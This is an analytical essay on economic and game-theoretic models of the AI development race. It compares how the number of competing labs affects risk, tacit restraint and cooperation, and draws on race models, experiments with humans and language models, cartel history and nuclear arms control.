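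The labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published all its capability findings. They would then all have the same knowledge, so a lab that did more research would bring every lab's arrival forward by the same amount. It would gain no lead and no better chance of the prize.

One lab's extra research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, not only its own. It moves the common arrival date and raises the shared hazard, each by 1/*N* as much as if all the labs had done the same. When the lab compares the two effects, the 1/*N* cancels, leaving *V* = *r*, so the number of labs no longer affects the pace.

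This requires publication to be complete and immediate. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and a lab that does some of its research in private has a reason to hurry again. Gan also leaves out foreign developers, who could read the same findings without joining the arrangement. Today's open-weight releases are neither complete nor immediate, so they are a poor test of the idea.

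### What does an additional developer bring with it?

Much of the effect of the number of labs in Gan's model comes from the assumption that the industry's total hazard is constant at a given research share, so each lab becomes less dangerous as the number of labs grows. Gan assumes this to isolate how labs respond to competition, but there is no obvious reason why opening a fourth lab would make the first three safer.

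The assumption matters because a lab's gain from speed barely changes with the number of rivals. Arriving a month earlier is worth 2.5% to 2.8% of a lab's expected payoff with anywhere from two to five labs. But the hazard the lab weighs against that gain, *V*/*N*, shrinks as *N* grows.

Gan therefore also considers the case in which each lab's hazard stays the same when others enter. With the prize again worth three times *B*, the hurdle is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Two labs and five labs therefore race equally hard, with about 35% of their compute going to research. But on Gan's figures the risk of a catastrophe is roughly 56% with two labs and 87% with five, mainly because more labs could cause one, and not because competition makes each lab more reckless.

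An additional developer may bring new resources or only take some from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

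They also find a critical market size. With fewer firms than this, each can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. With more, achieving it has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, as Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school's account of the research. The players in Tan's model race for the same reason. Since two players are already too many in that model, the critical number must depend on the details of the race, and nobody has shown that the present number of companies is below it.

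Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because they leave room for safety work as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. By the same logic, cutting everyone's compute could increase the risk in an industry that already has few firms.

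Gan concludes that more competitors increase the risk, and so do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but their experiments differ. Gan gives each new lab its own compute, so five labs have more in total than two, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among more firms. A start-up with new investors and newly built data centres resembles Gan's experiment. A merger resembles the fixed-compute experiment in reverse, as does a bankruptcy in which the remaining companies buy the failed company's chips.

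Gan's drop from 75% to 53% can't be used to estimate the effect of a merger, because a merged lab would have more compute than either of its parts. In Gan's model, doubling a lab's compute speeds up its capability research by about 40% if its research share stays the same, which would offset some of the benefit of having one fewer competitor.

### A model in which two rivals are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same three authors, reaches a different conclusion about the effect of the number of players. It models *N* players who each decide how few restrictions to place on the same risky technology. A player with fewer restrictions has a stronger product and a better chance of winning, but if any player exceeds an unknown danger level, everyone is destroyed.

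The risk depends only on the most reckless player. A player that is more careful than the others gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all the players are equally reckless. A player would become more reckless than the rest only if the benefit outweighed the risk of its own destruction, which is just as bad for it however many others would die. That benefit shrinks as the number of players grows, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

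Let *v* be the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and let *α* measure how much a stronger product improves the chance of winning. In Polborn's example, where risk rises in proportion to recklessness, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + (*N*² + *Nv*) / ((*N* − 1)*αv*)).

With *v* = 0.1 the formula gives these risks:

| | Two players | Three players | Five players |
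|---|---|---|---|
| Strength matters moderately (*α* = 3) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Strength is nearly decisive (*α* = 30) | 42% | 39% | 32% |

Adding players makes the race safer in both rows, though the importance of strength matters much more than the number of players. This result holds as long as no player values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe, and it applies only to the safest equilibrium. With any number of players, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone is completely reckless, because no one can reduce the risk alone.

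Polborn's model differs from Gan's mainly in the source of danger. Polborn's players all face the same unknown limit, as if the only question were whether this kind of AI is safe at all, so a level that is safe for one player is also safe for five. In Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab, each lab can have its own accident, so more labs mean more chances of an accident. Real developers probably face both kinds of danger. They use similar training methods, which may share a flaw, but any of them can also make its own mistake.

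Polborn also keeps the most reckless player's preferences fixed while adding others. In practice, a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally eager to win, and this can outweigh the benefit of the extra competitors. If *α* = 3 and the most eager of five players has *v* = 0.2, the risk is 8.5%, higher than with two players who both have *v* = 0.1.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy either too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, to learn from a rival's experience. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

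### When does a safe strategy survive?

In the models so far, each developer calculates its best choice. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams instead copy the strategies that have earned others the most. A team that ignores safety works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A team can be always safe, never safe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts safe and remains so only if every other team was safe in the previous round.

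In a short race the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. If all *N* teams are safe, each gets 1/*N* of the prize. If even one team is unsafe, the safe teams get none of it. When *u* teams are unsafe, each of them expects (1 − *p*)*s*/*u* of the prize, with the factor *s* because they collect it sooner. Adding up the payoffs over all the possible mixtures of teams gives 1/*N* for the safe strategy and (1 − *p*)*s*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*) for the unsafe one. The safe strategy does better when

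*p* > 1 − 1 / (*Ns*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*)).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the safe strategy survives only when the probability of a setback is above 78% with two teams, 88% with three, and 94% with five. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and one is enough to deprive the safe teams of the prize. Conditional safety has the same thresholds, because in a short race a team that starts safe has already lost to one that started unsafe.

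When *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, all the teams would be better off if everyone were safe. This threshold is 33% here, regardless of how many teams there are. With two teams, safety is better for everyone but fails to spread when *p* is between 33% and 78%. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94%, so most of this range already exists with two. Han and colleagues also considered the case where an unsafe team's setback harms the other teams, and found the same thresholds for a short race.

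In a long race, by contrast, the prize is remote, so the teams care more about their regular income. Let *c* be the income a team gives up in each round to be safe, and *b* the income that all the teams share. If nobody monitors the teams, the formulas of Han and colleagues imply that conditional safety beats constant recklessness whenever *p* is above *c*/*b*, with any number of teams. An unsafe team can exploit the others for only one round before they respond, and one round is a negligible part of a long race.

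In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of this game in groups of three to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern varied by model. The researchers call these findings exploratory. Models that recalled the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about what companies would do.

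### How far number matters without an agreement

Without an agreement, reducing the number of developers from three to two lowers the risk by about 20 percentage points in both versions of Gan's scenario and raises it slightly in Polborn's example. The case for fewer developers is somewhat stronger than the case for more, because each additional developer could cause an accident of its own and a larger group is more likely to include a reckless one. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and it could be small if the remaining developers take over the chips of the one that left.

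A race between two developers is not reliably safe either. The risk is about 7% in one of Polborn's cases and 53% in Gan's main scenario, mostly because the two differ in how dangerous the technology is and how much winning matters. All of these figures come from races in which developers cannot wait to see what their rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can wait, and both racing and pacing can be equilibria at the same intermediate level of risk, so we cannot predict which will happen just from knowing that there are only two developers.

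## When can a few rivals hold back without anyone enforcing it?

Most of the race models so far assume each developer decides only once. Real developers decide again every month, so they can speed up if a rival does. If each expects the others to respond this way, the threat may keep them all to a slower pace without a regulator, a contract or a fine. Economists have long studied the same mechanism as tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

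### How the threat of retaliation works

In the textbook case, *n* equal firms together earn a profit of 1 in every period as long as they all hold back, so each gets 1/*n*. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit until its rivals notice. After that, all the firms compete so hard that none of them earns anything. Let *δ* (delta) be what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today, so a patient firm has a *δ* close to 1.

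Holding back forever is worth 1/*n* + *δ*/*n* + *δ*²/*n* + …, which adds up to 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)). If the rivals notice after one period, cheating is worth 1 and then nothing. Holding back is therefore at least as good as cheating when

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need a *δ* of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8. Each of the five earns only a fifth of the profit by holding back and can take the other four fifths by cheating.

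Now suppose that the rivals take *k* periods to notice. The cheat collects the whole profit *k* times, which is worth (1 − *δ*ᵏ)/(1 − *δ*), and the condition becomes

*δ*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The table shows the lowest *δ* at which the firms can hold back.

| Periods until rivals notice | Two firms | Three firms | Five firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
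| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Two rivals that need four periods to spot cheating have to be more patient than five rivals that spot it after one.

In an AI race, *δ* probably depends less on interest rates than on the chance that there will be a next period. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone wins the race outright, *δ* is at most 0.9 a month. Two developers can then hold back even if cheating takes up to six months to detect. The limit is three months for three developers, two months for five, and one month for ten. If the monthly chance rises to 30%, two or three developers can still hold back if they detect cheating within a month, but five cannot hold back at all.

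A larger gain from cheating also raises the *δ* needed for restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, each developer gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it alone races and 2 if both race. If that game is repeated, restraint is possible when *δ* is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. If racing alone gave 6 instead of 4, the two developers would need a *δ* of 0.75, the same as four firms need in the textbook case.

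*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion. The formula shows why the number matters, but also that slow detection or a large prize can easily outweigh it.

The threat of retaliation also fails if everyone knows which period is the last, because cheating in that period can't be punished later. Since everybody will cheat then, restraint in the period before it earns no future reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so nobody holds back at all. With more than two developers, retaliation also hurts those who kept to the slower pace. And a rival might doubt that developers would carry out the threat, because a renewed AI race would endanger them too, while a price war costs firms only money.

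### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model is built around a danger that two firms share. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold, but if it goes above, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

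A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* when it races and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* when its rival does. If both race, profits therefore grow at *α* − *β*, and if both pace, they grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). Let *λ* be the hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, while the firms race. (If the hazard rises as they move further above the threshold, *λ* is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.) There are three cases:

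- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. Racing together earns both of them more than pacing together, even after allowing for a disaster, so they have no reason to slow down.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm whose rival will race whatever happens does better to race too.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

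In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of a firm's current profit, and racing forever is worth 0.345. But if a firm with a small lead paces alone until its rival catches up, and then races again, it gets only 0.340. The two firms may therefore keep racing even though both would prefer that they both pace, and even though each can see everything the other does.

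In the middle case, the threat to retaliate by racing forever is believable. Racing is an equilibrium there, so neither firm gains by slowing down alone once a race has started. Above the upper cutoff, the firms would not carry out the threat, but they don't need it to hold back.

Faster safety research favours pacing, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.45, which previously led only to racing, now rules out unconditional racing. The firms also have to start pacing before capabilities are far above the threshold. Otherwise, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that the leader prefers to keep racing.

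The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so a hazard too low to slow them down could still be far too high for everyone else. Outside enforcement would therefore matter most in the "only racing" case. If firms gave some weight to the harm a disaster would do to others, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

### Why hidden progress makes it harder to hold back

Fudenberg and Koh model hidden progress as a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability starts to earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead if both then race at full speed.

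At a low hazard the firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the lag, and at a high hazard they can sustain it however long the lag. In between, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. With the same *α*, *β*, *g* and discount rate as before and a constant hazard above the threshold, the formulas give a longest lag of 0.09 (in arbitrary units of time) at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. The lag can be about seven times as long at the higher hazard because a firm that cheats has more to lose from the race it sets off.

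Companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal models before release. Checks on how they use their chips could also shorten it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) earlier studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. In its model, the danger comes only from further progress, so it ends when both firms stop. At some point the danger becomes so high that a firm would stop if its rival already had. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, either can stop at that point knowing that the other will follow, so no equilibrium takes them past it.

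This argument works for any number of firms. With five, the fourth to stop knows that the fifth will follow, the third knows that the fourth will, and so on back to the first. But the number of firms can change how high the hazard gets before they stop. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's prize grows at a rate *b* with its own capability, and *γ* measures how strongly its share of the prize depends on being ahead. Two firms stop at the latest when the hazard reaches *b* + *γ*/2. The same calculation for *n* firms gives

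*b* + *γ*(1 − 1/*n*).

With *b* = 0.3 and *γ* = 1, two firms may continue until the hazard is 0.8, and five may continue until it is 1.1. The limit stays below 1.3 for any number of firms.

A firm has less reason to stop first if its rival would be slow to learn that it had stopped. In another example in *Racing to Ruin*, with a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped. With a hazard of 0.75, the same formula gives a limit of 10 units.

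Distrust can be a bigger obstacle to stopping than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and news of a stop takes 2 units of time to arrive on average. With the numbers of the last example and a hazard of 1, neither firm ever stops if each gives the other less than a 9% chance of being rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls as each becomes more confident that the other is rational, and it is at most about 4% when that confidence reaches 50%. The thresholds are this low because, at a hazard of 1, a race that neither firm stops ends in disaster after only 1 unit of time on average.

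When two rivals have little trust in each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could end an understanding to hold back, although a large one would help them. If each firm gives the other an 8% chance of being rational, they can stop together when each takes more than about 2.3 units of time to learn whether the other has stopped. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they can't, because each would rather race on until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news takes less than about 0.6 units.

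Both papers assume that firms can eventually escape the danger, by stopping or by waiting for safety to catch up. If some risk remains for good, a higher level of danger can prolong the race. A firm then stops only when another step of progress would raise its profits by a smaller proportion than

(increase in the hazard) / (discount rate + current hazard).

Suppose that each year of progress adds one percentage point to the yearly hazard and that firms discount at 5% a year. At a hazard of 5%, a firm continues only if another year of progress would raise its profits by more than 10%, but at a hazard of 15%, a gain of just over 5% is enough. The required gain falls because a firm that will probably not survive anyway has less future profit to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect.

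### What each side has to believe about the risk

In the model by Abraham and colleagues at the policy institute RAND, two countries face a similar problem, except that the main prize comes only once. In the earlier example, being first to AGI was worth 10 and being second was worth 2. Accelerating alone gained a country an extra 2, but the added risk lowered both countries' payoffs by 1, which made a one-time choice a prisoner's dilemma.

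In the repeated version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with a fixed chance of arrival each round. Suppose both threaten to accelerate for good as soon as either does. A country that accelerates first brings on the extra risk of 1 for certain, but benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If the countries' income before AGI is the same at either pace, restraint is worthwhile as long as the chance of AGI arriving before the rival responds is below 50%. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the rival has six rounds to notice, the same as two textbook firms with a *δ* of 0.9. Restraint is easier if the careful programme earns more before AGI. In the model, acceleration does not bring AGI closer. If it did, the rival would have less time to respond.

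Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will still have an incentive to accelerate until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risk. Common knowledge means that each side knows how large the risk is, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on.

Rivals may not hold back even if each privately knows the risk. In the earlier variation, where acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by 3, a country making a single choice might think its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) on average, and accelerating is worth 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only if *q* is above two thirds. A country that fully understands the danger would therefore still accelerate if it gave its rival only a 60% chance of understanding it too. If acceleration lowered payoffs by 10, a 20% chance would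 be enough for the country to hold back.

The number of developers matters here too. If a developer needed to be two-thirds sure that four independent rivals would all hold back, it would have to be about 90% sure of each one.

Common knowledge helps only if the risk is large compared with the advantage of being first. If both countries knew that accelerating did only 1 unit of harm, they would still face a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. The model also assumes that they assess the risk the same way, so it cannot show how they would come to agree, which may be the hardest part. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the model's limitations and add that the countries would need to verify each other's behaviour as well as share information about the danger.

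### What people do in a race game

Human players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment had much of what they needed to retaliate. After every round, each player saw the other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody could plan to cheat in the last round. But the players were strangers matched online and had no way to make an agreement.

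They also had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. The player who had moved furthest at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Even in the group with the highest risk, a player who chose Unsafe just once against such an opponent would win outright and earn about 99 on average, because the chance of a setback depended on the share of Unsafe choices. If both players in that group always chose Unsafe, each would earn about 7 on average.

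From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% risk groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group. The experimenters added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so risk alone may not explain the difference between those two groups.

Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, falling behind was estimated to lower the odds. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, is stronger than these results support.

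The players do seem to have retaliated, as the theory of repeated games requires, but the threat did little to prevent recklessness. One reason may be that a single Unsafe choice could decide who won the whole prize. Players who retaliated could catch up only by taking the same risk, and would lose if the race ended before they caught up. Seeing everything a rival does is evidently not enough to keep players from being reckless when a small lead is so valuable.

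### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the two-player race. The share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%, but human choices depended mainly on what the opponent had just done, while no single factor predicted this model's choices well.

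In games of three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which resembles the effect of falling behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than those in last place (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 84% of the time in these larger games, compared with 54% against a single rival. Group size could explain the difference, but the 84% covers whole races and the 54% covers only the first five rounds.

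The evidence that a model can recall the rules but apply them badly comes mainly from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In another test, renaming the choices could also change the model's behaviour, whereas it would not make a company's managers start racing.

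### What such games can show about real firms

Games like these are most useful for testing whether a proposed mechanism works at all. In the human experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, which makes it less plausible that private risk alone will keep competitors careful. The experiment also makes it more plausible that one competitor's recklessness encourages another's, but it cannot prove this because the experimenters did not control what each player's opponent did.

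The percentages themselves do not apply to AI companies. The winner's 100 points were worth £2, and each player decided alone within two minutes, whereas a company has months to decide and involves directors, lawyers and investors. Companies can also talk to each other, as the leading ones did about pacing in 2026, but they see much less of each other's work than the players did.

The human experiment also can't show whether smaller groups are more careful, because every race had two players. Experiments with groups of sellers in laboratory markets are more useful for that. But experimenters could use the race game to test the theory of detection lags quite directly, by hiding each player's choices for one round in some pairs and four rounds in others, and by letting some pairs agree on a pace beforehand.

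## What do cartels, arms races and treaties show about group size?

The idea that small groups cooperate more easily is much older than the debate about AI. Olson (1965) gave the best-known argument for it in *The Logic of Collective Action*, a book about collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group once anyone provides them.

A member who provides such a good pays the cost but gets only a share of the benefit. If the good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, a member who gets a fraction *F* of the benefit gains by paying for all of it when *FV* is greater than *C*. Suppose some safety research costs 10 and is worth 30 to an industry. If the industry has two equal companies, each gets a benefit of 15, so either would gain by paying the whole cost itself. If it has five, each gets a benefit of 6, so none would gain by doing so.

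Even a small group usually provides too little of a shared good, because each member stops paying when its own share of the benefit from one more unit no longer covers that unit's cost. Suppose *T* units of research cost *T* and are worth 40√*T* to the industry. The best amount for the industry is 400 units. If two companies shared the benefit equally, one would buy 100 units and the other would add nothing. With five companies, the total would be 16.

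The distribution of benefits matters as well as the number of members. If one of the five companies in the first example gets 40% of the benefit, it receives 12 for spending 10, so it would pay while the other four benefit for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Olson considered the outcome indeterminate when no member would provide the shared benefit alone but each can notice what the others do, so he did not claim that a small number is enough. Noticing matters, and it depends on the information members have as well as on their number.

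Olson also distinguished two kinds of group. A lobby for lower taxes welcomes new members, because they share the cost without reducing anyone's benefit, and it can succeed even if some stay out. Firms that restrict output to keep prices high want as few rivals as possible, but they need almost all their remaining rivals to take part, since one outsider can take the customers they give up. Each firm can therefore hold out for a larger share of the gains. Publishing safety research is more like lobbying for lower taxes, while slowing down AI development is more like restricting output, because a developer that refuses to slow down can take the lead.

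### Experiments with two to eight firms

Economists have tested the effect of group size in experiments where people play the part of firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, studied markets of two to five firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. Higher total output lowers the price, so firms earn more if they all limit production. Pairs limited production more than groups of four, and restraint was unlikely with more than three firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later experiments in which participants could not talk to each other and smaller groups also showed more restraint.

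More practice does not seem to help groups of four. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth extended a similar game to 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to limit their output, but no group of four did so permanently. Average output in the groups of four stayed above the Nash equilibrium for a single round.

Conversation makes a much larger difference. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had 168 students in Exeter set prices in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. Each firm chose a price from 0 to 100. The firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 customers, and tied firms split the sales. Firms had no costs. In most markets, the firms played 29 rounds without talking, then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before choosing prices. Their promises were not binding.

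The table gives the average selling price, leaving out the first five rounds of the experiment.

| Firms | Could not talk | Could talk | Could talk, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 63.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 58.6 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 38.7 |

Prices were higher with fewer firms, whether or not the firms could talk, but eight firms that could talk did slightly better on average than two that could not. The theory of repeated games in the last section does not predict this. After the first 20 rounds of each part, there was a 5/6 chance of another round, which in theory is just enough for six firms to sustain a high price and not enough for eight. In practice, groups of four and six failed when they could not talk, while groups of eight had some success when they could.

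Larger groups also found it harder to repair an agreement. After a round in which the price had fallen below 99, pairs that could talk returned to the maximum of 100 in the next round 19% of the time. Groups of four did so 9% of the time, groups of six 4% and groups of eight 1%.

Talking can have effects that last after it stops. Six other groups of four could talk only in the first part of the experiment, but their average price in the second part was still 67. Other groups, which could never talk, averaged less than 6 in the second part.

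*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) describes a later experiment with markets of two, four and six firms that chose output instead of prices. Pairs were better than larger groups at limiting output when firms couldn't talk, but the number of firms made no significant difference when they could. Both experiments suggest that group size matters most when members have to guess each other's intentions.

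The players had some advantages over AI developers. They saw every rival's price after each round, and a player who lost one round could start the next on equal terms. An AI developer might not discover for months that a rival has broken an agreement, and might never catch up. The experiments are therefore better evidence that talking helps people reach an agreement than that it would help AI developers keep one.

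### How long cartels last and why they fail

Cartels are agreements between firms to raise prices or divide up a market. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed dozens of studies of them. The average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years in different samples, but many cartels broke up within a year and some lasted for decades.

The evidence on whether smaller cartels last longer is mixed. In the legal scholar Richard Posner's 1970 study of American prosecutions, 52% of the cartels with up to ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the larger ones. There were only 28 larger cartels, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A study of legal American export cartels also found that those with more members lasted longer. Individual cases vary even more. Cartels of three or four railroads in the American Midwest lasted 1.7 years on average,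 while an association of Swedish brewers kept a cartel going for 50 years in an industry that had between 23 and 193 participants over that period.

These figures don't show that a large group is an advantage. Researchers mostly study cartels that a prosecutor has caught or that kept records, and a large cartel may be easier to catch. Two or three firms may also be able to keep prices high without forming a cartel, as pairs partly did in the laboratory. The most successful small groups would then be missing from the data.

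Large cartels usually had help from an industry association or a government. In a sample of 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, one or the other played a key role whenever there were more than about half a dozen firms. The Swedish brewers failed several times before they built a stronger association that could supervise its members.

Levenstein and Suslow also compared why about 50 cartels in 19 industries ended. New competitors ended just over a third, disputes over the terms of the agreement ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three cartels. In other samples, internal conflict accounts for up to 59% of failures, but that category includes both open disagreements and cheating.

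Cheating probably ended few cartels because the successful ones worked hard to prevent it. Some sold everything through a joint agency, so members could not secretly undercut each other. Members of the citric acid cartel of the 1990s shared their monthly sales figures, and a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. Firms preferred such arrangements to price wars, which hurt everyone. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may be a result of trouble as well as a cause, but these cartels relied on it less than the simplest theory of repeated games suggests.

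Cartels seem to last longer when their members put more weight on future profits, as the theory predicts. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* examined more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that they were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. High rates make future profits worth less.

Monitoring could not sustain a cartel in an industry that was easy to enter. American salt producers tried many ways of fixing prices in the nineteenth century, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two. Several studies found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market, so the number of firms outside a cartel may matter more than the number inside it.

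The high cost of entry at the frontier of AI should help an agreement between the leaders, but a pause gives existing followers time to catch up. Cartel members also earn more as soon as prices rise, whereas AI developers that slow down may lose revenue in return for a lower risk of disaster. An agreement on the pace of AI could therefore be harder to keep than a cartel of the same size.

### The nuclear arms race between two states

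The nuclear arms race is a direct test of whether having few parties is enough for them to coordinate. The United States and the Soviet Union owned more than 95% of the world's nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and their combined stockpile grew for about 40 years. The American figures below are from declassified government records, while the Soviet and Russian figures are outside researchers' estimates.

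| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | about 11,600 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | about 30,000 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | about 40,000 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | about 4,500 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each had only one serious rival, and from 1963 they had a direct communications link, but this wasn't enough to stop their nuclear stockpiles from growing. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, then shrank because the military retired older weapons, not because of a treaty.

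The first limits covered what each side could check from a distance. In negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 they agreed, with Britain, to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without inspections. They kept testing underground, where explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. The main parties were the same for both kinds of test, so their number cannot explain why they banned one and not the other.

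A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement did not limit them. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 11,600 nuclear warheads in 1970 to about 30,000 in 1980.

Large reductions in nuclear weapons came with on-site inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 shorter- and intermediate-range missiles, and their inspectors visited each other's bases. A treaty signed in 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, as counted under its rules, and provided for inspections.

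How much verification contributed to this is still disputed. The United States had photographs from spy satellites by 1960, 12 years before the first limit on launchers, so being able to check was not enough. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles and was more willing to accept a freeze. In the late 1980s it had a weak economy and a leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race. In autumn 1991, George Bush and Gorbachev promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections.

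Verification therefore looks more like a condition for most of the formal limits than the reason the two governments wanted them. It also did not make the limits permanent. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

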